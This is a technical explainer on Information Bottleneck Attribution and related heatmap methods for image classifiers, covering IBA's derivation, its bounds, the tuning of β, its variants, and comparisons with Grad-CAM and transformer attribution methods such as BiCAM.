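The objective rewards the information the code carries about the class and penalizes all the information it carries about the photograph, with the penalty weighted by β. As *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) explains, lowering β lets the best code carry more relevant information. Researchers first chose mutual information to measure both quantities by intuition. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), they found only later that this choice also solves a well-defined problem in data compression.

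Schulz and colleagues applied the information bottleneck principle to trained networks. They keep the network's weights fixed and use a noisy copy of one layer's feature maps as the code, so they only have to find how much noise to add to each activation.

### Mixing signal and noise

Write R for an activation at the chosen layer. IBA replaces it with:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε comes from a normal distribution with the feature's mean μ and variance σ² over many photographs. The mask λ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every activation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise reaches the next layer.

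Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activation in this photograph is 2. With λ = 0.5, the mixture has a mean of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The noisy value that reaches the later layers is enough to infer that the activation is probably above average, but not exactly how far above.

Each cell of a feature map counts as a separate feature with its own μ and σ. The top-left cell therefore has a different mean from the bottom-right one, which is sensible if rails usually appear near the bottom. According to the documentation for the IBA software library, about 10,000 photographs usually give decent estimates. μ and σ have to be estimated only once for each network and layer. The library also treats any σ below 0.01 as 0.01, because otherwise a tiny change in a feature that hardly ever varies would look extremely unusual.

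Matching the noise to the feature keeps the later layers' input close to its usual range. Setting activations to zero would not, because zero may be a rare value for a feature whose mean is 1. But mixing in the noise doesn't always preserve the feature's mean and variance. If λ were 0.5 for every photograph, the variance of the mixture would be 0.25σ² + 0.25σ², half the original. Schulz and colleagues also show that the mean can shift, because the mask depends on the photograph.

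Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises the broader concern that adding a bottleneck after training tests the network under conditions that were absent during training, which may make the explanation unfaithful. Murphy instead trains networks with the bottlenecks already in place. This removes the mismatch, but as with retraining for CAM, the resulting explanation is of a different network.

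### Why IBA uses an upper bound

IBA penalizes information, so it has to measure how much the mixture Z reveals about the original activations R. The usual tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q. Muñoz and Ramele (2026) describe it in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* as the average information lost by using Q to approximate P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q match.

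The mutual information is an average of KL divergences over photographs:

I[R; Z] = average of KL( P(Z | R) ‖ P(Z) )

P(Z | R) is the distribution of the mixture when the photograph is known. It is easy to write down because only the noise varies. P(Z) is the distribution over all photographs, and computing it is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible set of feature maps. Schulz and colleagues replace P(Z) with Q(Z), the distribution of the pure noise, in which every activation is normally distributed and independent of the others.

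To see what the replacement does, divide and multiply by Q(Z) inside the logarithm:

ln [ P(Z | R) / P(Z) ] = ln [ P(Z | R) / Q(Z) ] − ln [ P(Z) / Q(Z) ]

Now average both sides over photographs and noise. Each logarithm turns into a KL divergence:

I[R; Z] = average of KL( P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z) ) − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

The divergence being subtracted cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the result larger:

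I[R; Z] ≤ average of KL( P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z) )

Schulz and colleagues call the right-hand side the information loss. It is an overestimate, so a region can look more informative than it is. But an estimate of zero means that no information gets through from that region. IBA's guarantee that the prediction doesn't need such a region is based on this, though the guarantee has limits.

For a single normally distributed feature with λ fixed at 0.5, the true mutual information is 0.5 bits, but the bound gives 0.64 because the mixture has half the variance that Q assumes. Ignoring the links between features increases the overestimate. If two features always have the same activation, their two noisy copies together carry 0.79 bits, but IBA adds the two 0.64-bit bounds to give 1.28.

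The bound gets worse at layers closer to the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, computed IBA maps at successive layers of VGG-16 for a photograph of a broom. At the earliest layer, the information was spread almost evenly over the image and the broom had nearly disappeared from the map. They attribute this to the bound overestimating the information, which leads the fit to replace even useful features with noise.

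The other half of the objective, I[Y; Z], also needs a substitute. IBA uses the cross-entropy, which for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the chosen class. It is 0.11 when p is 90 percent and 4.6 when p is 1 percent. On average the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that remains about the class. Lowering it therefore raises a lower bound on I[Y; Z], as *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) notes in applying IBA to chest X-rays. The quantity to minimise is:

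L = cross-entropy + β × information loss

Both substitutions underestimate the original objective, so minimising L raises a lower bound on it. The mask that gives the highest bound may not maximise the objective itself.

### The information at one location

For two normal distributions, the KL divergence has an exact formula. If P has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and Q has μ₂ and σ₂, then:

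KL(P ‖ Q) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − 1/2

For one activation, the mixture has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The noise has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1/(1 − λ), and the means differ by λ(R − μ). Write z = (R − μ)/σ for the standardised activation, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its mean. Then σ cancels everywhere, and the information is:

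−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²z²)/2 − 1/2

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

| z | λ | −ln(1 − λ) | ((1 − λ)² + λ²z²)/2 | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.818 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.318 | 0.46 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9933 | 5.01 | 1.97 | 6.48 | 9.35 |

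An activation exactly at its mean can still carry 0.46 bits because the later layers receive a value with half the usual spread. Such a value indicates that the activation is probably close to average, which rules out many other photographs.

The sign of z makes no difference, because the formula squares it. A feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has z = −2 when its activation is 0, so at λ = 0.5 it carries the same 1.18 bits as an activation of 2. Grad-CAM would multiply the activation of 0 by a weight and get 0. IBA can therefore assign information to the absence of something, such as water in a photograph of a train, if the network uses that absence to rule out "ferry".

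As λ approaches 1, −ln(1 − λ) grows without limit, since an exact number with endless decimal places carries an unlimited amount of information. IBA can therefore measure only the information that gets through when there is some noise, not the information in the unaltered network.

### Fitting the mask to one photograph

The best λ balances the information loss against the cross-entropy. Suppose a network has only two classes, "train" and "ferry", and the score for "train" exceeds the score for "ferry" by 2z, where z is the standardised value of a feature that responds to rails. In this photograph z = 2, so without noise the gap is 4 and the probability of "train" is 98 percent. In the table, the cross-entropy is averaged over the noise and β is 0.1.

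| λ | Cross-entropy | Information loss (nats) | Total, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9933 | 0.02 | 6.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 |

The best of the three settings is λ = 0.5, because letting nearly everything through passes too much information and letting nothing through ruins the prediction. A feature that responds to the sky and affects neither score would leave the cross-entropy the same at every λ, so its best setting is 0, which lets nothing through.

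On a real network, Schulz and colleagues fit all the values of λ together, separately for each photograph. They call this the per-sample bottleneck.

1. Choose a layer. They used the end of ResNet-50's second stage of blocks, which the original ResNet paper labels conv3, and the layer conv4_1 in VGG-16. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, both have 512 feature maps of 28 by 28 cells, or 401,408 activations.
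2. Estimate the mean and variance of every activation from a large set of photographs.
3. Run the photograph through the network as far as this layer, store the activations and choose the class to explain.
4. Give every activation a parameter α = 5 and set λ = 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 0.993. This function, the sigmoid, keeps λ between 0 and 1 whatever value α takes.
5. Blur λ across neighbouring cells, using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1 cell.
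6. Make 10 copies of the activations, mix each copy with different noise and run the later layers on all of them. Compute the average cross-entropy and the information loss.
7. Backpropagate L to the parameters α and update them with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 1. Repeat steps 5 to 7 until there have been 10 updates.
8. Use the formula to compute the information in each activation with the final mask. Add up the values over the 512 feature maps at each cell, convert the sums to bits and enlarge the grid with bilinear interpolation. For a map in bits per pixel, also divide each cell's value by the 64 pixels that it covers.

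A learning rate of 1 suits such a short fit, though it would be far too high for training most networks. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Ten steps are then enough to take α from 5 to about −5, which lowers λ from 0.993 to about 0.007.

The value of β depends on whether a program sums or averages the information over activations. The information loss summed over 401,408 activations is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy, so Schulz and colleagues write their standard setting as β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations. The library uses the mean, so the same setting there is β = 10.

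The blur in step 5 prevents a regular grid pattern from appearing in the map. The pattern arises because max pooling and filters that move two cells at a time make the later layers use some cells more than others. Blurring the finished map would hide the pattern, but blurring during the fit also averages the gradients of neighbouring cells, so the optimiser finds a different mask.

One number in the paper doesn't match the formula, which matters when checking an implementation. Schulz and colleagues report an information loss of 2.5 per activation at the starting point for ResNet-50. With λ at 0.993, the formula gives 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) even for an activation at its mean, and the average over many photographs should be 5.0 nats.

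After the fit, the network usually gives the chosen class a probability close to 1. With masks fitted at the standard β, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy rose from 76.0 to 98.4 percent. This increase shows that the noise can remove evidence for other classes while keeping the evidence for the correct one. It doesn't mean the network has become a better classifier, because each fit used the correct label.

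This is because IBA uses the probability rather than the class score. In the earlier network with one feature map for windows and one for tarmac, the windows raised the scores for "train" and "ferry" equally, so IBA could replace their signal with noise without changing the prediction. The tarmac separated the two classes, so IBA would have to let its signal through, at least if most other photographs contain less tarmac. The IBA map would then highlight the tarmac, whereas Grad-CAM's map of the class score highlighted the windows.

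An earlier layer gives a finer map but makes the upper bound less accurate. Different layers can also give different explanations of one prediction. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the map from one layer highlights a barrel and the maps from two later layers highlight the top and the bottom of some wheels. No single layer gave the best map for most photographs. The paper's method fits one mask and applies it at several layers at once.

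### The readout version

The per-sample method optimizes a new mask for each image. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network, the readout network, to predict the mask directly.

The readout network takes feature maps from five depths of the classifier. In ResNet-50, these are the outputs of the four stages and the final fully connected layer. The method first resizes them all to the bottleneck's grid. Three convolutional layers then combine them, using filters that each cover a single cell. The prediction for a cell can still depend on a wide area of the image, because the late feature maps have large receptive fields.

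Each training step runs the classifier twice. The first run has no noise, and the readout network predicts λ from its feature maps. The second run mixes in noise according to λ and computes L. Only the readout network's weights change. Training makes 20 passes over the whole ImageNet training set according to the paper's text, but 10 according to its table of settings.

Once trained, the readout network produces a map from a single run of the classifier. It predicts λ from the feature maps, and the formula for the information then gives the map, with no noise or fitting. But training on ImageNet takes 10 to 20 passes, or 13 to 26 million training steps on single photographs. The per-sample method uses 100 noisy copies per map, so if one training step takes about as much computation as one noisy copy, the readout network saves computation only after roughly 130,000 to 260,000 maps.

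The readout network also has no input for choosing a class, so it produces one map per photograph and can't show the evidence for "bus" in a photograph of a train. It doesn't receive the correct label either, which makes its task harder. With the readout masks in place at the standard β, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.0 to 66.0 percent, so the masks must have removed information that the classifier needed for some photographs.

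The IBA code page recommends the per-sample version, which performed better in the authors' tests and needs only the means and variances. Speed is the main reason to choose the readout version, for example in a system that has to show a map beside every prediction.

### Cost, access and meaning compared with Grad-CAM

| | Grad-CAM | IBA, per sample | IBA, readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Means and variances from about 10,000 photographs | Means and variances, and training a second network |
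| Computation for one map | One forward and one backward pass | Forward and backward passes for 100 noisy copies | One forward pass and the readout network |
| Choice of class | Any | Any | None |
| Value of a cell | Weighted sum of activations, without a fixed unit | Estimated information in bits | Estimated information in bits |
| Same map every time | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

A graphics processor can handle 10 of the 100 copies at once, which shortens the computation. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Hong and colleagues report that an IBA map took 0.060 seconds on a standard vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier that divides the image into squares, and 0.168 seconds on a larger one. At those speeds, thousands of photographs can be explained in a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues' extension, which finds a mask for the pixels, took 24 seconds per photograph on VGG-16.

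Access to the network and to suitable images can be a bigger obstacle than time. Grad-CAM needs the activations and gradients for one photograph. IBA also has to change the activations while the network is running, and it needs a collection of photographs like those the network normally receives. A hospital that buys a classifier for X-rays may not have the images used to train it. It could estimate the means and variances of the activations from its own patients' X-rays, but the noise would then represent those X-rays rather than the training set, which could change the number of bits.

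IBA values are measured in bits and keep their scale, whereas normalising a Grad-CAM map removes its scale. Schulz and colleagues argue that IBA values can therefore be compared between regions, photographs and networks. Such comparisons need the same β throughout, because a larger β penalises information more heavily and lowers the values.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) list several weaknesses of methods like IBA in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*. The random noise makes the fitted mask vary between runs, and the map depends on β. The KL divergence is also never negative, so the map can't show evidence against a class, whereas a Grad-CAM map can before its final ReLU. Evidence against the class tends to end up near zero bits in an IBA map, so it looks the same as a region that made no difference.

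Zhu and colleagues also object that the bits don't directly measure a feature's effect on the prediction. The optimiser uses the prediction to choose λ, but the formula for the information contains only λ and z. Two activations with the same λ and z therefore get the same number of bits, even if removing one would damage the prediction far more. This seems to be the most important difference from CAM and HiResCAM, whose values are contributions to the class score when the rest of the network is linear, while an IBA value is closer to the amount of information that reaches the later layers.

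Their alternative, designed for CLIP, uses a single λ for all the activations and lets the noise shrink to zero, which removes the randomness and allows negative values. But without noise, a low λ only scales every activation towards zero. The result therefore depends on how the later layers respond to weakened activations, much as integrated gradients depends on an all-zero baseline. The method also no longer tests directly, as IBA does, whether the network needs a region.

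## Setting the information penalty and reading the result in bits

The setting β scales IBA's information loss to roughly the size of the cross-entropy, and it largely determines how many bits each region gets. The cross-entropy for one photograph is usually below 10. For example, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

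### Why β depends on the size of the layer

Schulz and colleagues' standard setting for β is 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer. For a layer with 401,408 activations, β is about 0.000025. With masks fitted at this setting, ResNet-50's activations carried 0.098 nats each on average, or about 39,000 nats in total. Multiplying this total by β gives a penalty of 0.98, which is the same order of magnitude as the cross-entropy.

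The k in the total cancels the k in β, so the penalty is always 10 times the average information per activation. With a fixed β, the penalty would also depend on the number of activations in the layer. VGG-16's first layer has 64 feature maps of 224 by 224 cells, which is eight times as many activations. At β = 0.000025, the penalty for the same average information in that layer would be 7.8, and the fit could reach a lower loss by sacrificing the prediction entirely.

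Dividing by k corrects only for the number of activations. The prediction may also need more information per activation in some layers than in others, so 10/k is a starting point for a new network.

### From 0.01/k to 100/k on ResNet-50

Schulz and colleagues measured the average information per activation and the network's accuracy with noise added. The bits per pixel and the penalties in the table follow from their figures. Without a bottleneck, the network's accuracy was 76.0 percent.

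| β | Nats per activation | Bits per pixel | Penalty | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 36.6 | 0.03 | 100.0% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 6.1 | 0.05 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 100.0% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 42.7% |

The reported starting value of 2.5 is half of what the formula gives. If these values are also half, the bits and penalties need doubling, but the comparison between rows stays the same.

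At a penalty weight of 100/k, keeping 0.098 nats per activation would add a penalty of 9.8, which is more than the loss of 6.9 from a blind guess. The fit therefore discards evidence for the class as well as evidence against it, and accuracy collapses. At weights of 1000/k and above, Schulz and colleagues got a uniform map and a probability of zero for the correct class.

At 0.01/k the penalty is so weak that the fit ends with more information than it started with. Readers can learn little about the prediction from such a map. If λ is almost the same everywhere, the information formula varies only with the standardised activation z, so an oddly shaped cloud could look as important as the locomotive.

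The same thing happens when λ is close to zero everywhere. This may explain a result in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which introduced M2IB, a version of IBA for CLIP. Very small and very large values of β gave maps with similar relative importance, although the small values let nearly all the information through and the large values almost none. A colour bar in bits shows this difference, which is lost when the map is normalised.

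Between the extremes, a lower β enlarges the highlighted area. For captions mentioning a sea and a bridge, M2IB highlighted only part of each, probably because CLIP relied on a few patterns. Lowering β until the map covered the whole bridge would hide the evidence of this.

### What the bits count

In Schulz and colleagues' example from VGG-16, the faces of some monkeys get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets close to zero. These values can't be read as bits of evidence for the class, because their total is far too large. With the penalty set to 10/k, the average of 1.1 bits per pixel adds up to about 57,000 bits for the whole photograph, whereas picking one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes only 10 bits.

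Most of the information that gets through is irrelevant to the class or duplicates information in other activations. A region with 3 bits per pixel therefore doesn't necessarily add three times as much to the score as one with 1 bit per pixel.

The number of bits also depends on β. The average rises by a factor of 2.5 when β falls from 10/k to 1/k, although the network predicts the right class almost every time at both settings. A caption that gives bits without β is therefore incomplete.

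The assumption that activations are independent and normally distributed inflates the numbers further. Schulz and colleagues justify the normal distribution by noting that activations tend to follow it after a convolutional layer. But ResNet-50's blocks end in a ReLU, so a feature can be zero in most photographs and large in a few, and the formula can then assign it more information than it could possibly carry. Suppose a feature is 10 in one photograph out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Learning that it is active conveys at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But its z is then almost 10, and at λ = 0.5 the formula assigns it 18.3 bits.

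### Choosing β for a new network

Schulz and colleagues tried seven values of β, from 0.001/k to 300/k, and chose the one that did best in a test of the heatmaps. The test compares the damage to the prediction from covering the most highlighted parts of the photograph with the damage from covering the least highlighted parts. On ResNet-50 the scores were 0.573 for 1/k, 0.572 for 10/k and 0.534 for 100/k, where higher is better. A tenfold change in β can therefore alter the number of bits considerably but leave the ranking of regions about equally good.

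M2IB was more sensitive. The M2IB paper compared 27 combinations of β, noise variance and layer on 500 image-text pairs separate from the test set. Each combination was scored by removing the highlighted parts, retraining CLIP and measuring how much worse it became. The scores for photographs ranged from 5.63 to 12.72. The maps were usually better when the penalty and the term that rewards a good match were similar in size, so comparing the two is a useful check on any network.

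The following procedure combines these ideas.

1. Set aside a few hundred photographs for tuning, and choose the class that the network predicts for each one.
2. Fit masks at 0.1/k, 1/k, 10/k and 100/k. In the IBA library, the corresponding settings are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.
3. After each fit, run the network with the noise still on and record the probability of the chosen class. The library has a function for this, `restrict_flow()`. Reject any β at which the probability often collapses.
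4. Compare the penalty with the cross-entropy that the network would have without any signal. If the penalty is only a few hundredths of a nat, the fit has little reason to remove anything.
5. Run a removal test on the remaining settings. If two do equally well, take the larger β, because it lets through less unnecessary information.
6. Use the same β for every photograph and network in the comparison, and print it beside the map.

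The noise-free alternative from Zhu and colleagues has no β to tune. They tested it on CLIP by keeping only the highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs and measuring how much the match with the text fell. The drop was 0.90 with their method and 1.16 with M2IB. On Flickr8k, the drops were nearly the same, at 1.45 and 1.47. Users of the method still have to choose a layer. On ImageNet, the drop for photographs was only 0.69 at layer 3, but Zhu and colleagues used layer 9 because the maps of the text were much better there.

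### Why accuracy rises above 76 percent

The unmodified ResNet-50 misclassified 24 of every 100 photographs, but only 1.6 with masks fitted at 10/k. So for at least 93 percent of the photographs it originally got wrong (22.4 of 24), IBA found a pattern of noise under which the network gave the right label.

The fit can do this because it receives the label. Accuracy never rose above 76.1 percent with masks from the readout network, which doesn't receive the label.

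Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a train as "bus", and an engineer fits the mask to the correct label, "train". IBA may replace the windows and the road with noise, keep the rails and get "train" with a probability near 1. The map shows that the rails would be enough for "train" once the evidence for "bus" is gone. The engineer has to fit the mask to "bus" to find out why the network predicted "bus".

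This also affects correct answers. If the network gave "train" a probability of only 40 percent, the fit may raise it to 99 percent by removing whatever had lowered it. The map then looks the same as one for a photograph that the network classified with high confidence.

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, describe a similar problem in models that match images with text. When a caption has nothing to do with the picture, a bottleneck method still searches for regions that support it, producing what they call a forced explanation. They attribute this to an objective that treats every caption as equally reliable. Their method adds a small network that estimates how reliable each pair is and reduces the pressure to fit unreliable pairs, which suppresses the map for a mismatched caption.

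A simpler safeguard for a classifier is to print the class's probability before and after adding the noise, which shows how much the fit had to change the network's prediction. Another is to fit a mask for a class that is plainly absent. If "airliner" gets a high probability and a tidy map in a photograph of a train, then a tidy map for "train" is weak evidence that the network detected a train.

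### Limits of the zero-bit guarantee

If a region scores zero bits, the network can do without it under the noise, provided the prediction survives. The network may still use that region when no noise is added. With the penalty set to 100/k, most of the map is dark, but the network gives the right class only 42.7 percent of the time. In a photograph where it fails, a dark region may contain what it needed. Treating dark regions as unnecessary therefore requires checking that the network still predicts the right class with the noise added.

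The guarantee also applies to only one mask at a time. In a photograph of two locomotives, IBA may keep the left one and replace the right one with noise, then do the opposite on another run. Each map correctly shows that the network can classify the image without one of the locomotives, but combining the two dark regions would wrongly suggest that it can do so without both.

A more serious problem is that the noise has the same mean as the feature it replaces. Suppose an engineer estimates the means from photographs that nearly all show rails along the bottom. A rail-detecting feature might have a mean of 4 there, with little variation, and an activation of 4 in the photograph to be explained. The noise is then also close to 4, so IBA can replace the signal without harming the prediction. The rails get zero bits even if they add more to the "train" score than anything else, in which case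 CAM would highlight them. The photographs used to estimate the means and variances should therefore include plenty of scenes without the suspected shortcut.

The network may also need the pixels under a cell that shows zero bits. At conv4_1, the layer that Schulz and colleagues used in VGG-16, each cell covers a square 8 pixels wide but has a receptive field 60 pixels wide, so a single pixel can influence around 50 cells. If a wheel lies under a dark cell, information about it may still reach the classifier through a bright cell 20 pixels away.

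In practice the values are rarely exactly zero. After ten steps, λ can fall to about 0.007, which leaves roughly 0.05 bits in a cell with 512 ordinary activations. This is negligible compared with the 72 bits of an average cell at 10/k.

### Blur, grid patterns and random variation

Schulz and colleagues' 28 by 28 grid is a compromise between the blurrier maps of later layers and the poorer information estimates of earlier ones. To get the benefits of both, *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* computes maps at several layers and keeps only the regions that exceed a threshold in all of them. On chest X-rays, this raised the mean intersection over union with doctors' boxes from 0.114 for ordinary IBA to 0.189. The combined map is more precise, but it omits any region that is bright at only one layer, even if the network used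 it there.

Smoothing the mask prevents the grid pattern and keeps the fit from concentrating on tiny areas, but it also limits the detail. On a 28 by 28 grid, the standard blur turns a single bright cell into a spot about 19 image pixels wide, measured at half its peak value. A map without smoothing can look sharper, but its fine structure may come from the grid pattern rather than from the photograph.

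The map also varies slightly between runs, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the many local optima where the fit can settle. Running IBA five times with different random seeds takes five times as much computation, but plotting the average beside the spread shows which bright regions are stable.

### Finding the evidence that IBA drops

Repeated runs may not recover the second locomotive, because the fit may select the same one each time. The chest X-ray paper therefore uses Inverse IBA, which looks for the smallest part of the signal whose removal ruins the prediction.

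Inverse IBA passes the fraction 1 − λ of each activation to the classifier, instead of λ, and rewards a high cross-entropy, while the penalty still pushes λ towards zero. A λ near 1 then marks an activation that the fit had to remove. If an image contains two locomotives, removing only one leaves the prediction intact, so the fit has to remove both, and the heatmap highlights both.

The paper shows the difference on an X-ray in which doctors had scored six regions of the lungs for the severity of COVID-19. The classifier had to detect whether any region had a score of 3. IBA highlighted two such regions, which were enough for the answer, while Inverse IBA highlighted all of them. Inverse IBA also highlighted a region with a score of 1, which suggests either that the classifier used that region as evidence or that the method removed more than it needed to.

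Inverse IBA's maps don't always match the doctors' markings better than IBA's. On that set of X-rays, the overlap for a score of 3 rose from 0.222 to 0.243, but on the other set the mean overlap fell from 0.114 to 0.088. It makes sense to compute both maps because IBA shows evidence that is enough for the prediction, while Inverse IBA shows what has to be removed before the prediction fails.

### InputIBA: moving the bottleneck to the pixels

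InputIBA, an extension by Zhang and colleagues, adds the noise to the photograph itself, so there is no coarse grid to enlarge. Ordinary IBA can't be applied directly to the photograph because its estimates are worst near the input, so InputIBA first uses a deep layer to estimate roughly which pixels matter.

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer. Zhang and colleagues used conv4_1 in VGG-16.
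2. Look for a noise mask on the pixels that has the same effect at that layer. One model adjusts the pixel mask while a second tries to tell the resulting activations from those that the IBA mask produced. Training continues for 20 passes, until the two sets are hard to distinguish.
3. Fit the final pixel mask with a new penalty that charges little for pixels that step 2 let through. This takes 60 steps, with a β of its own, which Zhang and colleagues set to 20.

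Write g for a pixel's value in the mask from step 2, m for its value in the final mask and z for its standardised brightness. The information that the penalty counts for this pixel is:

ln[(1 − gm)/(1 − m)] + ((1 − m)² + m²(1 − g)²z²) / (2(1 − gm)²) − 1/2

This is IBA's usual formula when g is 0, and the penalty falls to zero when g is 1. For a pixel with z = 2 and m = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats when g is 0 and only 0.03 nats when g is 0.9. The final fit therefore concentrates on pixels that the deep layer needed and removes most of the others.

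InputIBA's maps are much finer than IBA's. Zhang and colleagues compared the maps with the boxes marked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a score that is higher when more of a map's brightness falls inside the box. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. They then deleted pixels from the photographs, starting with those brightest on the map. The average class probability was 0.045 with InputIBA and 0.090 with IBA, where lower is better. When they instead added the brightest pixels to a blurred photograph, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.710 and 0.713. InputIBA thus seems better at finding pixels whose loss damages the prediction, but no better at finding pixels that are enough to restore it.

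InputIBA also works on networks whose layers don't preserve a spatial grid. On a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, IBA gave high values to every word in one example, while InputIBA picked out words that expressed an opinion.

However, the method is slower, at 24 seconds a map, and more complicated, because the user has to choose two values of β as well as the settings for the two models in step 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this complexity may discourage people from using it.

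InputIBA's heatmap shows the final mask m, which runs from 0 to 1, so it can no longer be read in bits. Its penalty isn't a general upper bound on the information, because step 2 adapts the reference noise to the photograph. Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument to images very close to the original. The method still treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels are usually very similar. Because it starts from an ordinary IBA fit, a locomotive that IBA dropped in step 1 will probably stay dark in the final map.

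## Applying the methods to vision transformers

A vision transformer represents a photograph as a row of vectors instead of a stack of feature maps. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 14 by 14 grid of squares and turns each square into a patch token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't belong to any square. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, and a linear layer then computes the class scores from the class token alone.

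Tokens exchange information through attention. In each block, every token receives a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. For the class token, that average is:

o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector that a linear layer computes from token j, and the attention weight αⱼ sets how much of vⱼ the class token receives. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. Each block of ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel attention heads, each with its own weights and values. The block adds the result to the token's old vector, and a small network then processes each token separately.

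### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

To compute a Grad-CAM map, a program drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 layout. The first number of every token forms one grid, the second number forms another, and so on, giving 768 grids that Grad-CAM treats as feature maps.

The last layer, which is the usual choice, gives a blank map here. After the last block, the network computes the class score from the class token alone, without using the patch tokens. Changing a patch token at that point doesn't affect the score, so the gradients for all 196 patch tokens are zero, and so is the weight of every grid.

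The program therefore has to read the tokens before the last attention layer. A good place is the output of the normalisation layer at the start of the last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token.

Some transformers don't have this problem. Swin merges neighbouring tokens as it goes. For a photograph of this size, it ends with a 7 by 7 grid, which it averages before the linear layer. Plain CAM is therefore exact at that grid, as in a ResNet.

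Averaging the gradients causes problems even at a usable layer. Suppose the class token attends to two patches with one value each, and the class score equals the token's attention output. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient at each patch is that patch's attention weight.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
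| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Patch A contributed three times as much as patch B, but Grad-CAM makes patch B three times as bright. It weights both patches by the average gradient, 0.5, so the map doesn't show which one the class token used more.

### A token can carry information from elsewhere

Unlike a cell in a convolutional network, a token can receive information from any part of the photograph in the first block. Each token keeps some of its original content because the block adds to the old vector instead of replacing it. But by the last block, a token over the sky may also carry information about the locomotive. A bright patch over the sky in the heatmap may therefore mean only that the class token picked up information about the locomotive from there.

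*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that certain tokens store context about the whole image and often dominate heatmaps.

Attention rollout, a method from 2020, is meant to trace these transfers. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each block, gives half the weight to the token's own previous vector, and multiplies the results across blocks. Suppose the class token gives a sky token an attention weight of 0.5 in the last block, and that sky token gives a locomotive token 0.8 in the block before. Rollout halves both weights and credits the locomotive token with 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for this route. But it ignores the value vectors, so a token with a large attention weight gets credit even if its value adds nothing to the score. It also produces the same map for every class.

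### BiCAM: evidence for and against a class

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) combines attention weights, values and gradients in a method called BiCAM, which can be applied to ViT-B/16.

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the attention weights and value vectors from the last 8 of the 12 blocks.
2. Backpropagate the class score to the class token's attention output in each of these blocks. Call the gradient for one head g.
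3. Recompute the class token's attention weights at a temperature of 2, which means halving the numbers that go into the softmax. This makes the weights more even.
4. For each patch and head, multiply the attention weight by the dot product of the value vector and g.
5. Add up the results over all heads and blocks, arrange them in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it.

The value for patch j is therefore:

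M(j) = Σ αⱼ × (vⱼ · g)

BiCAM never applies a ReLU, so a patch that lowers the score keeps its negative value. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" was the reverse. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change, so removing the patch may not raise the score.

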